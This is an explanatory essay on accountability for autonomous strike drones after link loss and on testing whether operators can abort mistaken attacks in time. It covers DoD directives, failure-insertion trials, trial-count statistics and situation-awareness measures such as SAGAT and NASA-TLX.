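The hypothetical strike drone lost its link 15 seconds into a 40-second attack run on a parked truck, and a bus stopped beside the truck 5 seconds later. Both versions of the directive allow the drone to continue, because an operator had already selected the truck. The drone must break off if the truck leaves the permitted area, but it does not have to break off because of the bus unless its designers set a limit covering nearby vehicles.

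Those who insist that a human be able to intervene during the attack would have the drone abort when the link failed, while those who rely on the commander's prior judgement would let it continue for the remaining 25 seconds if the commander had good reason to think the road was quiet.

### Choosing a new target after the link fails

Now suppose the truck leaves before the drone arrives, and the drone searches the valley and bombs a different truck. The 2012 rule prohibited this for a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 text, the drone is an autonomous weapon, and US policy permits its use if the senior officials have approved that mode or the deputy secretary has waived the review. An exception applies if the operator had selected a particular convoy that includes the second truck.

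No person has seen the truck, so the attack depends far more on prior judgement here. The commander needs to have known what else was likely to be in the valley, how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and how long the search would last. A rule that requires human intervention during the attack would prohibit this use.

### Who answers for each attack

Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the laws of war. It doesn't set out who is to blame when an attack goes wrong, but a fair division would follow the decisions each person could make:

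| Person | Target chosen before the link failed | New target chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Identifying the truck and approving the attack on the evidence then available | Switching on the search, if that was the operator's decision |
| Commander | Allowing attacks that nobody can recall in that place | The area, time and description of targets, and what was known about civilians there |
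| Officials who tested or approved the weapon | Accepting the tracking software's error rate | Accepting the search mode and its error rate |
| Developers | Faults they knew of and did not report | The same |

The operator shouldn't be held responsible for the bus, because it arrived when nobody could see or stop anything. The commander might be, if buses used that road every few minutes. In the second attack, the operator may have had no part in the choice, and most of the responsibility shifts to the people who set the limits and approved the mode. The same applies to a drone launched without a link, like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

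Critics such as Human Rights Watch warn of a gap in accountability. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's use. Both are partly right, because there will always be people to question, but each may have acted reasonably, and a court generally needs more than a bad result to convict anyone. A state can still owe compensation for what its forces did. The gap is easier to close in advance, by naming one commander who accepts the risk of every attack that may finish while the weapon is out of contact.

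Investigators will also need evidence, and a drone that explodes destroys the sensor data it recorded after the link failed. The control station should therefore keep the last picture the operator saw, the limits the drone had confirmed, the software version and the time of the last contact.

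## Testing whether an operator can intervene in time

Records like these help investigators after an attack has gone wrong, but a tester can also collect them before a drone enters service, by making simulated attacks go wrong on purpose and counting how many the crew stops. The test needs a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "With one drone attacking and two searching, on a link that drops out for up to 4 seconds at a time, the operator stops at least 95% of attacks on wrong vehicles before the bomb leaves the drone." A claim like "The operator maintains effective supervision" is too vague to test.

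To stop an attack, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, judge it correctly and get a command to the drone before the action becomes irreversible. A trial should test these steps together, because an operator may reach the right judgment too late.

### Choosing what goes wrong

The table of decisions for the hypothetical strike drone is a good source of failures to test. The software could label a bus as a truck, or lose the truck behind smoke and lock onto a van. A bus could pull up after the operator has approved the attack. Some of the test failures should produce no warning, since operators find these hardest to catch.

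The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a more systematic method called system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts take each command and ask what happens if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. For an abort key, they would list a missed abort, an abort of an attack that should have gone ahead, an abort after the drone has released its bomb, and a key press too brief for the drone to register.

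The guidebook describes a team that used this method on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the software and the human were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe might not have been safe. If the team had tested only the operator's reactions, it could have blamed the operator for these faults. The method's results depend heavily on the analysts' expertise, so even a long list of failures may be incomplete.

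### Setting the conditions and choosing the crew

The tester then sets the link quality, the deception and the task load. Some outages should come in the last seconds of an attack, when jamming is most likely, and some requests from other drones should arrive just as the error appears. The test should also combine these difficulties, because an operator may cope with a 4-second outage or a second drone but not both at once.

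The test crew should resemble the people who will use the drone, with the training and shift length they will have in service. Engineers who built the drone are poor substitutes because they know how it tends to fail. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) requires representative users and a representative environment for cybersecurity tests, and the same standard makes sense for tests of jamming and wrong labels.

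### Inserting failures without warning

Crews can agree to a trial in which some attacks will go wrong, without being told which ones. Most attacks have to go right, or the crew will soon suspect every target. Pilots in simulators have taken longer to respond to events they didn't expect, so a crew waiting for a failure will probably respond faster than it would in ordinary operations.

Keeping failures rare requires many hours of testing. If one attack in 20 goes wrong and each attack takes 10 minutes, a tester who wants 59 errors has to run 1,180 attacks, which takes about 197 hours. Twenty crews could share this at about 10 hours each. Much of the testing has to happen in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt when the crew misses an error.

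The sound attacks also show which crews abort too readily. An operator who calls off every attack will stop every mistaken one, so the tester should also report how many sound attacks the crew called off. A commander who loses half of all sound attacks this way will be tempted to remove the abort key.

### Recording each step

Suppose the software locks onto a bus 20 seconds before release. The record of a successful intervention might look like this:

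| Event | Evidence | Seconds after the error |
|---|---|---|
| The error becomes visible | Recording of the operator's screen | 1 |
| The operator notices | Operator zooms in or speaks to a colleague | 7 |
| The operator judges | Operator says it is a bus | 11 |
| The operator commands | Station logs the abort key | 12 |
| The drone receives the command | Drone's own log | 13 |
| The drone turns away | Drone's own log | 15 |

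The operator had 5 seconds to spare. If the tester recorded only "attack stopped", this result would look the same as an attack stopped with half a second left. Recording the time of each step also helps to explain failures. If the operator notices the problem late, that suggests a fault in the display or too heavy a workload, whereas if the operator presses the key promptly but the command reaches the drone too late, that suggests a problem with the link. The station and the drone need synchronised clocks, because an error of 2 seconds between them could hide a delay or make one appear where there was none.

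Noticing is the hardest step to record. An eye tracker can show that an operator looked at the bus, but Nguyen, Lim and colleagues point out in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) that people sometimes look at a thing without taking it in. The operator's first relevant word or action is a more reliable sign of noticing, although it comes a little later.

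### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a trial finds that the link is up for 70% of errors. When it is up, the operator notices 80% of errors, judges 85% of the noticed ones correctly and acts in time on 90% of those. Then

share of errors stopped = 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.43

Of 1,000 errors, the link is up for 700, the operator notices 560 of those and judges 476 correctly, and about 428 abort commands take effect in time. More than half of the errors get through, even though each of the four steps succeeds at least 70% of the time. Even a crew that never made a mistake could stop at most 70% of the errors, because the link is down for the rest.

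Easier trials of the same crew and drone would give much better results:

| Trial | Calculation | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic link, no warning | 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 | 43% |
| Perfect link, no warning | 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 | 61% |
| Perfect link, crew told which drone to check | 0.85 × 0.90 | 77% |

The real gap could be larger, because a crew that knows where to look may also judge faster.

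The 70% has to be the share of errors that happen while the link is up. This may be much lower than the share of flight time with the link up, because jamming can both cut the link and put the drone in situations where its software makes mistakes. Each later figure has to be measured on the cases that passed the earlier steps. Multiplying a noticing rate from one experiment by a judging rate from another could give a badly wrong answer, since people who notice late have less time to judge.

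### How many trials are enough

Suppose a crew stops every error in 59 independent trials. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

This is just under 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With 58 trials the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high. The number rises quickly for stricter claims:

| Trials with no misses | Miss rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
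|---|---|
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 29 | 10% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |

Ten perfect trials may impress visitors, but they are compatible with a crew that misses one error in four.

If the crew misses one error, the tester needs 93 trials to support the same 5% claim. The tester has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because someone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually pass a crew that should fail.

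The trials also have to be independent. If one operator does all 59, the result mostly reflects that operator's performance, and if every trial uses the same bus on the same road, it mostly reflects how well people recognise that bus. The result holds only for the conditions tested. A tester who wants the same assurance for a good link and a poor one, each with one drone and with six, needs 59 flawless trials in each of the four combinations, or 236 in total.

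### Asking what operators know and how they feel

Many tests measure situation awareness or workload instead of interventions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions such as where drone 3 is, whether the truck is moving and which drone will attack next. The tester then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

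Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, compared 38 tools across 14 reviews and found the most evidence for SAGAT. SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These figures are encouraging, but they depend on the researchers' expectations being right. A rival method, which asks questions while the screens stay on, detected the expected difference 64% of the time. Mica Endsley, who created SAGAT, wrote a review comparing the two methods.

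Researchers disagree about whether the freezes disturb people. In two studies in 1995, Endsley found that they did not, and that memory limits did not distort the answers, but some later reviewers consider the method intrusive. Freezing causes a more basic problem in a trial of interventions because it pauses a task that depends on timing, and a question about buses can prompt the operator to look for them. The tester should therefore use SAGAT in separate runs.

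The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the awareness questionnaire from the vibrating-vest experiment, is quicker. Operators fill it in after a mission. But an operator who never saw a bus can't report missing it, and may feel well informed. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT, and that SART scores tend to follow confidence and workload. In the vest experiment, Wang and colleagues found that SART ratings of the situation's demands correlated with a separate measure of workload in all six conditions, at 0.55 to 0.90.

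That separate measure was the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* gives average scores, from 19 articles, of 25.3 for easy versions of a simulated set of pilot tasks and 62.8 for hard ones. The combined score can hide the problem a tester is looking for, because an operator who rates time pressure at 100 and everything else at 20 gets a simple average of only 33. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions the arithmetic of combining the ratings.

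A low workload score isn't necessarily a good sign, because a bored operator may report little work and still miss a rare error. A high score is at least a useful hint about where to look for problems. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles.

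If the claim being tested is that operators stop wrong attacks, testers can observe directly whether they do. A perfect SAGAT score for awareness doesn't establish this, because the operator may still press the key too late. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, warn testers not to infer good awareness from good performance, because awareness makes good decisions more likely without guaranteeing them. Their warning is right if the aim is to measure awareness, since behaviour reveals little about what operators know.

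Awareness scores are more useful for explaining why an operator failed. They can also reveal lucky successes, such as when an operator aborts because of a fuel warning but never sees the bus that should have prompted the abort.

Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, found that operational tests measure awareness inconsistently and mostly by survey. They suggest scoring the reports crews already send their commanders against what was really there. This would avoid pausing the test to question crews or asking them to rate their own awareness, but they stress that nobody has validated it yet. It would also miss anything a crew saw but didn't report.

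### What official guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of autonomous systems, the last main check before troops receive them. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it goes outside its expected performance, and how well they can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". Test plans must include conditions that could push the system past its limits, and testers must combine live equipment with simulation to explore failures safely.

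This is close to the trial described here, but the manual sets no pass mark, deadline or minimum number of failures, and it leaves testers to define how much testing is adequate. It doesn't tell them to surprise the crew, so a programme could apparently comply by announcing each failure beforehand. The manual also excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it wouldn't cover a language model that writes an operator's reconnection summary.

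The 2025 guidebook deals with earlier, developmental testing and is advice, not an order. It recommends different tests for different human roles:

| Person's role | What the guidebook tells testers to examine |
|---|---|
| In the loop | Whether the display supports an informed decision |
| On the loop | Whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds well |
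| Out of the loop | Whether the system works reliably within the commander's intent |

Testers who follow only the guidebook's advice for a person on the loop will leave a serious gap. Software that mistakes a bus for a truck usually doesn't detect the error, so it raises no alert. A crew could respond perfectly to every alert and still miss all such errors. The guidebook's separate advice on failure testing, which covers invalid inputs and slow networks, could fill part of this gap if testers applied it to the crew as well as the software.

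The guidebook also says that questionnaires are not enough and that measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are still immature. *DoD Manual 5000.101* likewise calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. A heart-rate monitor can help identify an overloaded operator, but it can't show whether the operator would have stopped an attack.

### Which results are public

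Published experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the task. The GPS-spoofing study with student pilots is a fair test of whether people notice a problem, but it involved no data link. The delivery-drone experiment tested quick decisions, but the screen prompted people each time. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a one-second sound alerted people to every hazard, and they only described what was approaching. None of them measured how often a trained military crew, working without warning over a failing link, stops an attack on the wrong target.

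Armed forces have the best opportunity to measure this, but they generally don't publish the results. The missing figures include:

- how many inserted errors crews caught, and under what link conditions
- how many real abort commands arrived too late
- how often the software mislabels each type of civilian vehicle
- how many drones each operator was supervising at the time.

Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew that crews miss most errors during 8-second outages would know how long to jam. *DoD Manual 5000.101* applies even to programmes under special access controls, a strict form of secrecy, so testers may do good work that outsiders never see.

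Government testers also have incomplete information. According to the guidebook, companies may withhold important data by calling them proprietary, and adversaries conceal their plans and mislead observers. The testers therefore have to guess at some of the jamming and decoys to use in a trial, and a crew that passes may still meet something the testers didn't think of.

An armed force could publish the design of a trial without revealing its weak points. It could disclose how many errors it inserted, whether the crew expected them, whether the link was degraded and whether the operators came from ordinary crews or the developer's staff. A legal reviewer with access to classified results should ask for the same details before relying on a success rate, because a crew that stops 77% of errors in an easy trial may stop only 43% in a realistic one.
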